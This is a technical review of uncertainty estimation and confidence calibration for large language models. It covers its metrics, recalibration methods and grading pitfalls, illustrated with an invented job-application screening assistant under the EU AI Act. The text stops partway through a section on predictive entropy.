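# Uncertainty estimation in large language models: methods, calibration and use as evidence of legal compliance

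## What uncertainty means for a language model's answer

A large language model is a program that continues text piece by piece. Its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. Uncertainty estimation assigns an answer, or a question, a score meant to indicate how far people should rely on the output. A system can use this score to withhold a doubtful answer, look for more evidence or pass the case to a person. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute such scores. Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 of them in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* and pointed out that the resulting scores do not all mean the same thing.

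Take an invented case. A company sells employers an assistant, built on a language model, that reads a job application and judges whether it shows a qualification the vacancy requires: a forklift licence, say, or a nursing registration. For each application the assistant outputs "shown" or "not shown", a sentence of explanation, and a confidence score, meaning a number from 0 to 1 for how likely that particular judgment is to be correct. Before release the company draws 1,000 judgments, and recruiters check each one by hand against the applicant's documents. They find 900 right and 100 wrong. (Right means right about the documents. If an applicant holds the licence but forgot to mention it, the correct judgment is "not shown".)

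The EU's AI Act sets binding technical requirements for AI systems in certain uses and products, and classes these systems as high-risk. They generally include software that screens job applications. The provider, the party that develops the system or places it on the market, must show that the system is accurate and robust. Would a good confidence score help the provider show this?

### From a prompt to an answer

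A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

The picking can go two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting named temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

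$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Scotland is", and at temperature 1 it gives Edinburgh a probability of 0.70, Glasgow 0.20 and Stirling 0.10. It will name a wrong city 30% of the time. With the same raw scores, it will name a wrong city 9% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 48% of the time at temperature 2. What the model has learned is the same at all three settings. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, remark that choosing a temperature effectively means choosing a different language model. Any figure for how much a model's answers vary therefore needs to be reported with the temperature used.

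Sampling is the main reason one prompt can yield different answers. Small changes in wording also matter, since "capital scotland" and "What is the capital of Scotland?" are different inputs with different probabilities. But answers can differ even when the wording is identical and the temperature is 0, a setting that should remove chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

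The texts differed because of rounding. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the company rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out the same. Both birthplaces are correct, so the output had varied without any error.

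### Four quantities that go by one name

When people call a model "90% sure", they may mean the probability it assigns to a string of words, the probability that its claim is true, how often it gives the same answer when asked again, or how confident the answer sounds to a reader.

The probability of a string is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

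where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the answer. It belongs to an exact wording. "Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh" make the same claim but compete for probability, and length alone drives the product down: twenty tokens at 0.9 each come to about 0.12.

The probability that a text appears in a body of writing is different from the probability that it is true. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, a theoretical paper from 2022, uses separate symbols for the two. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) show how much they can differ, using the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates written text will reproduce whatever people tend to write about coins, and models favour heads even for a fair coin. A model trained to give the best single answer should predict heads every time, because that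 maximises accuracy, so its token probability for heads should approach 1. Neither figure is 0.6, and Wagner and Abend argue that to get 0.6, one should have the model report the probability as part of its answer. They consider it a category error to complain that a tuned model's token probabilities exceed its rate of correct answers, since the two were never supposed to match.

Token probabilities can help rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, even though they shouldn't be read directly as the chance that an answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They used the probability that a model gave to its chosen option in multiple-choice questions, or to the word "true" when asked to check its own short answer. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen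 wrong one 75 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Asking a model the same question again can show whether it tends to repeat its answer. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) want a model's language to reflect this tendency. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer next time, and "I am uncertain" that it might well contradict itself. The researchers say explicitly that these statements describe the model's state, whether or not the answer is correct.

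Steyvers and colleagues also showed people explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. On a measure of how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, readers scored 59 to 60%, only slightly better than chance, while the models' own probabilities scored 75 to 78%. Readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence without making them any better at spotting errors. These models are now outdated, but the findings about readers probably still apply. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which summarizes controlled studies of AI advice, reports that uncertainty wording can change how much people rely on an answer, and that citations can increase trust even when they support the claim poorly.

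Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured versions of all four on the same outputs. These are their averages for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning, on competition mathematics (AIME) and on a much harder set of expert questions (HLE):

| Quantity | AIME | HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of final answers correct | 0.628 | 0.063 |
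| Confidence computed from token probabilities | 0.909 | 0.726 |
| Agreement when reasoning steps are resampled | 0.734 | 0.653 |
| Decisiveness of the wording | 0.834 | 0.680 |

The levels in different rows are not strictly comparable, because the token figure is rescaled and the last three rows average over reasoning steps, while the top row concerns final answers. The changes between columns are more informative. Accuracy falls by nine-tenths, while the other measures fall by about a fifth or less. Those other measures also disagree with one another. Across models and tasks, decisive wording correlated fairly well with token confidence (a rank correlation of 0.63) but hardly at all with agreement under resampling (0.10).

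### A false belief that comes back every time

The distinctions matter most when a model has firmly learned something false. Suppose that the body which issues forklift licences renamed them some years ago, and that licences under the old name remain valid, but the assistant's model has learned that they lapsed. An applicant encloses a valid old licence, and the assistant outputs "not shown" with a token probability of 0.97. It gives the same verdict in all of twenty further runs. The explanation reads, without any hedge, "The applicant's licence is no longer valid." The token probability, the agreement between runs and the wording all indicate high confidence, although the claim is false.

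A language model can give the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) calls such errors "stubborn" and finds that they look statistically the same as knowledge, unlike "transient" errors, which change from one sample to the next. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as self-consistent only if 15 randomly sampled answers all mean the same as the model's preferred, wrong answer. Across nine open models of increasing size, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. A widely used score that measures disagreement among sampled answers distinguished varying errors from correct answers well, but did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse, on self-consistent errors.

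Those models date from 2024, but the problem persists. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, collected wrong answers to which instruction-tuned open models had assigned an average token probability of at least 0.95. When they sampled ten more answers to each question, 68.4% of these errors recurred with the identical invented name or fact. The models are small by today's standards, at 7 to 14 billion parameters. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a related figure for a much stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, though it covers only high confidence, not repetition. When judging whether texts contained hallucinations, gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 88% of its decisions, and these included 69% of its errors. Its error rate was therefore roughly three times higher below 0.9 than above, so the score was informative. But a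 person who reviewed only the decisions below 0.9 would miss more than two thirds of the mistakes.

Yona and colleagues call confident errors "honest mistakes", which can be corrected only by giving the model better knowledge. Evidence from outside the model can at least expose them. Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from another family consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model made self-consistent errors. In the recruitment case, the outside evidence is the check by recruiters, who know that the old licence is valid and reach their verdict independently of the model.

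### Questions, answers and sources of doubt

In Wang and Zhang's notation, a confidence score $C(x,y)$ applies to one answer $y$ to an input $x$. An uncertainty score $U(x)$ measures how uncertain the model's output is for that input, and need not be a probability. A common choice for $U$ is entropy, $-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)$, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads across answers. In the Scottish example at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.80 (with natural logarithms), while the token-based confidence in Edinburgh is 0.70.

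High uncertainty often accompanies low confidence, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that the literature sometimes uses the terms interchangeably. But the two can differ. A model asked to name any city in Scotland may give widely varying answers, all of them correct. The difference mostly disappears when the assistant answers only "shown" or "not shown", because the probability of one answer determines the probability of the other. It returns when the assistant writes free text. Inverting an uncertainty score always produces a score that can rank answers like a confidence score, but it doesn't ensure calibration, which would mean that answers scored 0.8 are correct eight times in ten.

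Uncertainty can also have different sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not answer without knowing the country. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the toss of a fair coin, where no amount of further training will improve on 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data or access to a reference source can reduce it. A model may have one kind without the other. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can have learned the relevant fact perfectly and still give varied answers because the question is ambiguous.

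The right remedy for the recruitment assistant's uncertainty depends on the source of that uncertainty. If an application mentions "the safety course" without naming the level, it is ambiguous, and it is sensible to ask the applicant. If the application clearly identifies a certificate that the model has never come across, the assistant needs a register of certificates or a better model.

Telling the cases apart in practice is harder. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tried to do so by clarifying the question and measuring how far the uncertainty fell. It fell most where the diagnosis was ambiguity, as hoped, but on one benchmark it also fell by about half where the diagnosis was missing knowledge. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, were already old. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) judges the two-way split too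 crude for language models, and Herbold and Lemmerich drop it from their framework, partly because researchers compute both kinds by the same general method. The split still seems useful for asking what would help, but the output alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. The false rule about old licences, for example, comes from a gap in learning, yet the output shows no spread.

### What the provider can see

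A company's access to the model determines which of these quantities it can measure. With white-box access, it can read internal signals, such as token probabilities and the activations inside the network. With black-box access, it sees only outputs, so it can ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers. Some commercial services have offered partial access by returning probabilities for a few top tokens, and Steyvers and colleagues worked with the top five. But Wang and Zhang observe that many mainstream commercial models are available only through restricted interfaces that expose neither token scores nor activations, so only black-box methods are feasible. A recruitment software company that rents its model from a large laboratory may well be in that position, even though it is the provider of the assistant. The employer that uses the assistant,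 the deployer in the Act's terms, may see even less than the provider does, with only a verdict, a sentence and a number to go on.

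## How to judge a confidence score

The confidence score a recruiter sees beside a verdict can be good in two ways. Calibration means that the score matches how often verdicts with that score are right, and discrimination means that scores are higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

Write $c$ for the confidence score of an answer, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The score is calibrated if, for every value $q$ that it takes,

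$$P(y = 1 \mid c = q) = q$$

so that of all answers scored 0.8, 80% are correct. This is a claim about a population of answers, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out. It doesn't tell anyone which answers make up the other 20%.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and call their scores $c^+$ and $c^-$. Then

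$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^+ = c^-)$$

A value of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and 0.5 is guessing.

Judging a confidence score requires both calibration and AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, its score is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use this case to argue that calibration can't be the only test, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the two measures for the same reason. AUROC isn't enough on its own either, because halving every value of a calibrated and informative score makes the values far too low without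 changing the AUROC.

Real models come close to both extremes. Wang and Zhang had models reason about a question, answer it and state a confidence. On CoQA, which asks questions about short passages, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was off by only 1.0 percentage point on average, with an AUROC of 0.68. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen3-30B had a slightly better AUROC of 0.71, but its confidence was off by 58 points. The main reason for the difference in confidence error is probably the difficulty of the questions. GPT-5-mini got 96% right, so high confidence was nearly always justified, while Qwen3-30B got 35% right.

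### The measures on 1,000 judgments

Suppose the recruitment company tests its assistant on a second, harder batch of 1,000 applications, with more unusual certificates. Recruiters find 800 judgments right, against 900 in the first check. To keep the arithmetic simple, the assistant uses only three confidence values:

| Confidence | Judgments | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
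| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of answers that are correct against their confidence scores. If the scores are calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Here all three points lie below it, so the assistant is overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the size of the bin:

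$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the assistant this gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07.

The Brier score and the log score need no bins, because they compare each confidence directly with the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

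Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. A right judgment at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the Brier sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. Over the batch, the Brier score is 0.1475 and the log score is 0.471. The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily, and a single wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 makes it infinite.

The AUROC compares every right judgment with every wrong one, which gives 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs. The right judgment has the higher confidence in 86,100 pairs and the same confidence in 53,800. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (86,100 + 26,900) / 160,000, or about 0.71.

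Compare this with a scorer that says 0.80 every time, and with a corrected version of the assistant that says 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 for its three groups:

| Scorer | ECE | Brier | Log | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant as built | 0.07 | 0.1475 | 0.471 | 0.71 |
| Assistant, corrected | 0 | 0.142 | 0.448 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

Replacing the assistant's score with a constant would give the company the best ECE, because the constant is perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help decide which applications need a second look. The constant ranks last on the Brier and log scores.

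### Why honesty pays under some measures

The Brier and log scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that the best strategy for anyone who wants a good score is to state the true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a judgment has a true chance $p$ of being right and the assistant says $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. With $p = 0.7$, saying 0.7 costs 0.21 on average and saying 0.95 costs 0.2725. The squaring matters. Under a penalty equal to the plain distance between confidence and outcome, saying 0.7 would cost 0.42 and saying 1 only 0.30, so the rule would reward bluster.

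A proper score is also the sum of two parts, a result that *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds on. One part is calibration error, and the other is the uncertainty that would remain even if every group had the right confidence score. The assistant's Brier score of 0.1475 consists of 0.0055 from miscalibration and 0.142 from groups that still mix right and wrong judgments. The constant's 0.16 comes entirely from the second part. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because a poor value may come from miscalibration, weak discrimination or difficult cases.

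ECE isn't proper, because a scorer that always gives the same confidence can get a lower expected ECE than one that reports the true chances. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers answers whose true chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One scorer reports each chance exactly, and another always says 0.5. With 1,000 answers and ten bins, the honest scorer's expected ECE works out at about 0.03 and the constant scorer's at about 0.01. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the honest scorer spreads its answers over ten bins and so picks up more random error. The paper shows that squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy, with suitable weights, removes the incentive to misreport.

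### What a threshold buys

Often the company wants only to know what happens if it accepts the confident judgments and sends the rest to a recruiter. Coverage is the share of judgments it accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. If the assistant accepts only the 0.95 group, coverage is 60% and risk 10%. Adding the 0.80 group raises coverage to 90% and risk to 16.7%, and accepting everything gives 20%. A risk-coverage curve joins these points, and *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists the area under it among its measures. The constant scorer offers no such choice, since its only options are all or nothing. (Whether the 10% would hold for new applications is a separate question, which conformal prediction tries to answer.)

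A 10% error rate in the accepted group still means 60 errors that no recruiter looks at, out of 200.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard it as less useful for deployment than calibration, because it doesn't show whether the scores match how often the answers are correct. That seems right where a recruiter reads the score, or where the company weighs it against the consequences of an error. If the software only sorts applications into a queue for review, the company mainly needs a good ranking, and it can set the threshold by looking at errors on checked cases. According to the survey in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, most methods based on agreement among sampled answers have a track record only for ranking, not calibration.

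Matta and colleagues also require confidence scores to obey the laws of probability, which none of these measures tests. They took questions that need two steps and compared the model's confidence on the full question with its confidence after it had received the answer to the first step. The shorter task can only be easier, so confidence on it should be at least as high. When confidence was the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, the model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, was less confident on the shorter task 31% of the time. Two other scores broke this rule less often, but mostly because they were close to 1 regardless of the question. An assistant that multiplies its confidence that a licence is genuine by its confidence that the licence is still valid relies on its scores obeying these laws.

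### Recalibration

If judgments that the assistant scores at 0.95 are right only 90% of the time, the company can lower that score to 0.90. Recalibration uses labelled examples, which are judgments that someone has already marked right or wrong, to learn a rule for adjusting the scores. The model and its answers stay the same.

Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a temperature $T$, as in sampling, but uses the $T$ that gives the best log score on the labelled examples. For a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, the raw score is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. On the 1,000 judgments the best $T$ is about 1.4, which turns 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 into 0.89, 0.73 and 0.57. ECE drops from 0.07 to about 0.02. It can't reach zero because dividing the log-odds by a constant never brings a confidence above one half down to one half.

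Platt scaling also fits a shift:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

where $s$ is the raw score. With $a = 0.87$ and $b = -0.35$ it recovers 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 almost exactly. Isotonic regression drops the formula altogether and fits whatever rising staircase matches the data best. Being so flexible, it needs more examples. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a worked recipe for a decision model called Laya, reports an average ECE of 0.143 before recalibration, 0.108 after isotonic regression and 0.073 after temperature scaling, with each method fitted separately to every bucket of items. The simpler method may have won because each bucket held few examples.

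None of this improves discrimination much. Temperature and Platt scaling keep the answers in the same order (as long as $a$ is positive), so the AUROC remains 0.71 and the top group still contains the same 60 errors, although its confidence scores are more accurate.

The labelled examples also have to resemble the cases the system will be used on. Suppose a rule is fitted to warehouse applications, where the assistant's top group is right 90% of the time. If that group is right only 75% of the time on nursing registrations, the corrected score of 0.90 will be 15 points too high for nurses. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, call the need for representative data the most significant limitation of their method. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen résumés, recommends small pilot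 studies on the specific job profile. The scores in that audit were ratings of candidates from 0 to 100, not confidence scores, but their meaning also depended on the model. The cutoff that separated shortlisted candidates from the rest ranged from 53 to 73 across models.

Wrong labels also distort confidence scores. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted labels in the data used for both training and recalibration. The models' average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above their accuracy with clean labels, 4.6 points below it with 10% of labels wrong, and 24 points below it with 40% wrong. Between clean labels and 10% wrong, ECE only fell from 7.0% to 6.4%, because it doesn't measure the direction of the gap. The experiment doesn't separate the effect on training from the effect on recalibration.

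A company that rents its model will usually have to make its own calibration measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Any such figures would describe benchmark questions, not job applications.

### Bins and small samples

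Real scores usually take many values, so the expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bins begin and end. Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose half the answers in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 88% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the gap is zero, but the score is misleading because the more confident answers are right less often. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can only make the calibration error look smaller.

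Limited data has an opposing effect. The share of correct judgments in each bin differs from the true share by chance, and because ECE takes absolute values, these deviations add up instead of cancelling. Berta and colleagues note that this tends to make the binned estimate too high. A perfectly calibrated assistant with the same three groups would still have an average ECE of about 0.014 on 1,000 judgments and about 0.04 on 100. The measured 0.07 is therefore well above noise in the large sample but much less convincing in the small one. Even in the large sample, it is doubtful whether the bottom group is miscalibrated. With 50 of 100 judgments correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, just reaching the stated confidence of 0.60.

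More bins mean fewer answers in each. In a toy example with nine answers, *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) doubles the bins from five to ten and leaves half of them empty. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the estimate stabilizes only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. The paper mentions one proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of answers.

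The effect of binning on expected calibration error (ECE) varies. For Laya's original scores, five binning rules gave an ECE from 0.133 to 0.156, but under every rule temperature scaling came out best and the uncorrected scores worst. Lu and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, moving from 5 bins to 2,000 reversed the relation between calibration error and predictive quality, so which models looked better depended on the number of bins. Two thousand bins is an extreme choice, but whoever reports the ECE chooses how many to use.

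Some newer measures avoid bins. Smooth ECE pools evidence from nearby scores, giving closer ones more weight. Berta and colleagues fit a recalibration rule on part of the data and measure how much it reduces a loss on the rest. They use this reduction as their estimate of the calibration error, and on average it is no higher than the true error. The estimate is therefore good for detecting miscalibration, but a low value is weak evidence that the scores are well calibrated, because a better rule might have reduced the loss further.

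### Who marks the answers

All these measures require knowing which answers are right. The recruiters in the example check documents by hand, but researchers studying thousands of free-text answers use automatic graders. A common one, ROUGE, counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Another is a second language model that judges the answers.

The choice of grader can greatly change how well a confidence score appears to work. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested a score based on token probabilities, using Mistral 7B's answers to questions that people had typed into Google. The score's AUROC was 0.852 when ROUGE marked the answers and 0.584 when GPT-4o mini did. Three people also marked 200 answers, picked so that many were cases on which the graders disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o mini scored 0.723 against the human consensus and ROUGE scored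 0.142. Both figures would presumably be higher on ordinary answers. These models date from 2024, but the problem lies in the marking and would affect newer models too. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), switching from a word-overlap grader to a small Llama judge raised the measured accuracy on 790 questions from 25.9% to 54.6%, partly because the first grader had left 36.5% of answers as ambiguous. The AUROC changed little, from 0.571 to 0.599. But a confidence score calibrated under the first grader would not have been calibrated under the second, because the accuracy it should match had more than doubled.

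Random grading errors are the milder problem. If a grader flips each mark with probability $p$, independently of everything else, and right and wrong answers are equally common, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p$$

as Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) derive in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. The value slides towards 0.5. The slide is steeper when right answers dominate. If a grader flipped 10% of the marks in the 1,000-judgment batch, it would mark 80 good judgments wrong and 20 bad ones right, and the AUROC would drop from 0.71 to about 0.64. ECE would rise from 0.07 to 0.13.

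Grading errors do more harm when they correlate with the confidence score, because they can make a bad score look good. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* and observed it in a comparison of 7 graders, 8 scoring methods, 4 models and 4 datasets. The correlation came from answer length. String probabilities give long answers low confidence, and some versions of ROUGE also penalise them because the extra words dilute the overlap with a short reference. The score then predicts the grader's mistakes as well as the model's. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, competed well under several such graders but came last under model judges. Santilli and colleagues recommend model judges, which agreed best with human marks on 450 answers, but warn against using the same model to produce the confidence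 score and mark the answers.

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much someone could improve a method's ranking by choosing the most favourable grader. The lowest token probability in an answer, a very simple score, ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases using an average of several judges, and in 50% using the most favourable grader. Even without such selection, results were noisy. With a single model judge, the AUROC had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, as large as many of the differences between methods that papers report. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation.

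A provider can keep an automatic grader and correct it with a smaller set of human marks. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that the grader marks right, and people also mark $m$ answers, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the corrected accuracy as

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

where $\hat Y_j$ is the grader's mark and $Y_j$ the human one. Suppose a model judge marks 86% of 5,000 judgments right, and on 300 others that recruiters also check, it is 6 points more generous than they are. The corrected figure is 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals for a similar correction. Both concern overall accuracy, but a provider could apply the same idea within each confidence group, if it has enough human marks in each.

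### Averages that hide groups

Of the 600 judgments with confidence 0.95, 540 were right. Suppose 500 of them concerned certificates issued in the company's own country, with 480 right, and 100 concerned foreign certificates, with 60 right. The assistant would be slightly underconfident about the first group (0.96 right) and far too confident about the second (0.60 right). The combined figure of 0.90 would hide both facts, and applicants with foreign certificates would be the ones harmed.

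A confidence score can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on particular kinds of question. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a score that is overconfident on citations for theorems, underconfident on American state capitals and perfectly calibrated overall. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case in Mistral 7B, a model that is now old. The researchers asked it for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored its confidence by agreement among repeated answers. The overall reliability curve was close to the diagonal, but while calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people, it was very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

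Fedorova and colleagues found a similar split in 2026 between groups that nobody would think to list in advance. They tested a newer small model, Qwen3-8B, using a confidence score that they had already recalibrated by topic. Among computer-security answers scored between 0.7 and 0.8, average confidence (76.1%) was close to accuracy (74.7%). But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model's written reasoning compared several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the other 53 answers. The samples are small, but a gap of 40 points is hard to attribute to chance.

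The proposed remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a list, even where the groups overlap. The algorithm finds the combination of group and score level with the largest error, taking into account both the gap between confidence and accuracy and the number of answers affected. It replaces the score for those answers with the share that were correct, and repeats until no large errors remain. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the Brier score fell from 0.233 for the raw confidence to 0.137 after ordinary recalibration, 0.127 after correcting by topic, and 0.112 after adding groups based on the reasoning.

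The groups used to check calibration must be based on something visible at the time of the judgment, such as the type of certificate or the country that issued it. Matta and colleagues correctly observe that any calibrated score fails on the subset of answers that are wrong, since all of them should have had a confidence of zero, but this is an unfair test because nobody can identify that subset before marking. Each group also needs enough checked cases. With 60 right out of 100, the true share for foreign certificates could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, and if the company then splits those hundred by country, most of the groups will be too small to support any conclusion.

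## Estimates from token probabilities and internal activations

The examples so far assumed that the recruitment assistant already had a confidence score. A provider with enough access to the model can compute one from the numbers the model produces while generating an answer. Some methods need only the probability of each token, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, call grey-box access. Others use the vectors inside the network or change its weights, so the provider has to run the model or have the cooperation of whoever does.

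### The probability of the answer

Take an answer of three tokens to which the model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product, 0.36, is the sequence probability. The usual correction for its bias against long answers is to take the geometric mean over the $T$ tokens,

$$\bar p = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\Bigr)$$

which is about 0.71 here. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, about 1.41. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model was choosing at each step. All three figures come from a single answer and cost almost nothing extra, provided that the interface returns token probabilities.

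Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that dividing an answer's log-probability by its length relies on the assumption that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. This is sometimes roughly true, but if the correct answer to a trivia question is usually a name, a long answer is evidence of a possible error, and dividing by length discards that evidence.

Averaging also hides a single low-probability token. Suppose the assistant writes an eleven-token sentence about when a licence expired. Ten tokens have a probability of 0.99, and the year, the only one that matters, has a probability of 0.40. The product is again 0.36, but the geometric mean is 0.91.

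The company could avoid this by scoring only the verdict and ignoring the explanation. This works less well if the assistant reasons before giving its verdict. The probability of "not shown" then depends on the reasoning already generated, and it may be close to 1 even if a second run would have produced different reasoning and the verdict "shown".

### Predictive entropy

Predictive entropy is the entropy introduced earlier, $H(x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\ln p(y \mid x)$, taken over whole answers. Nobody can compute this sum directly for free text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different texts of ten tokens, and the model would have to score each one. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore estimate it from $S$ sampled answers:

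$$\hat H(x) = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \ln p(y^{(s)} \mid x), \qquad y^{(s)} \sim p(y \mid x)$$

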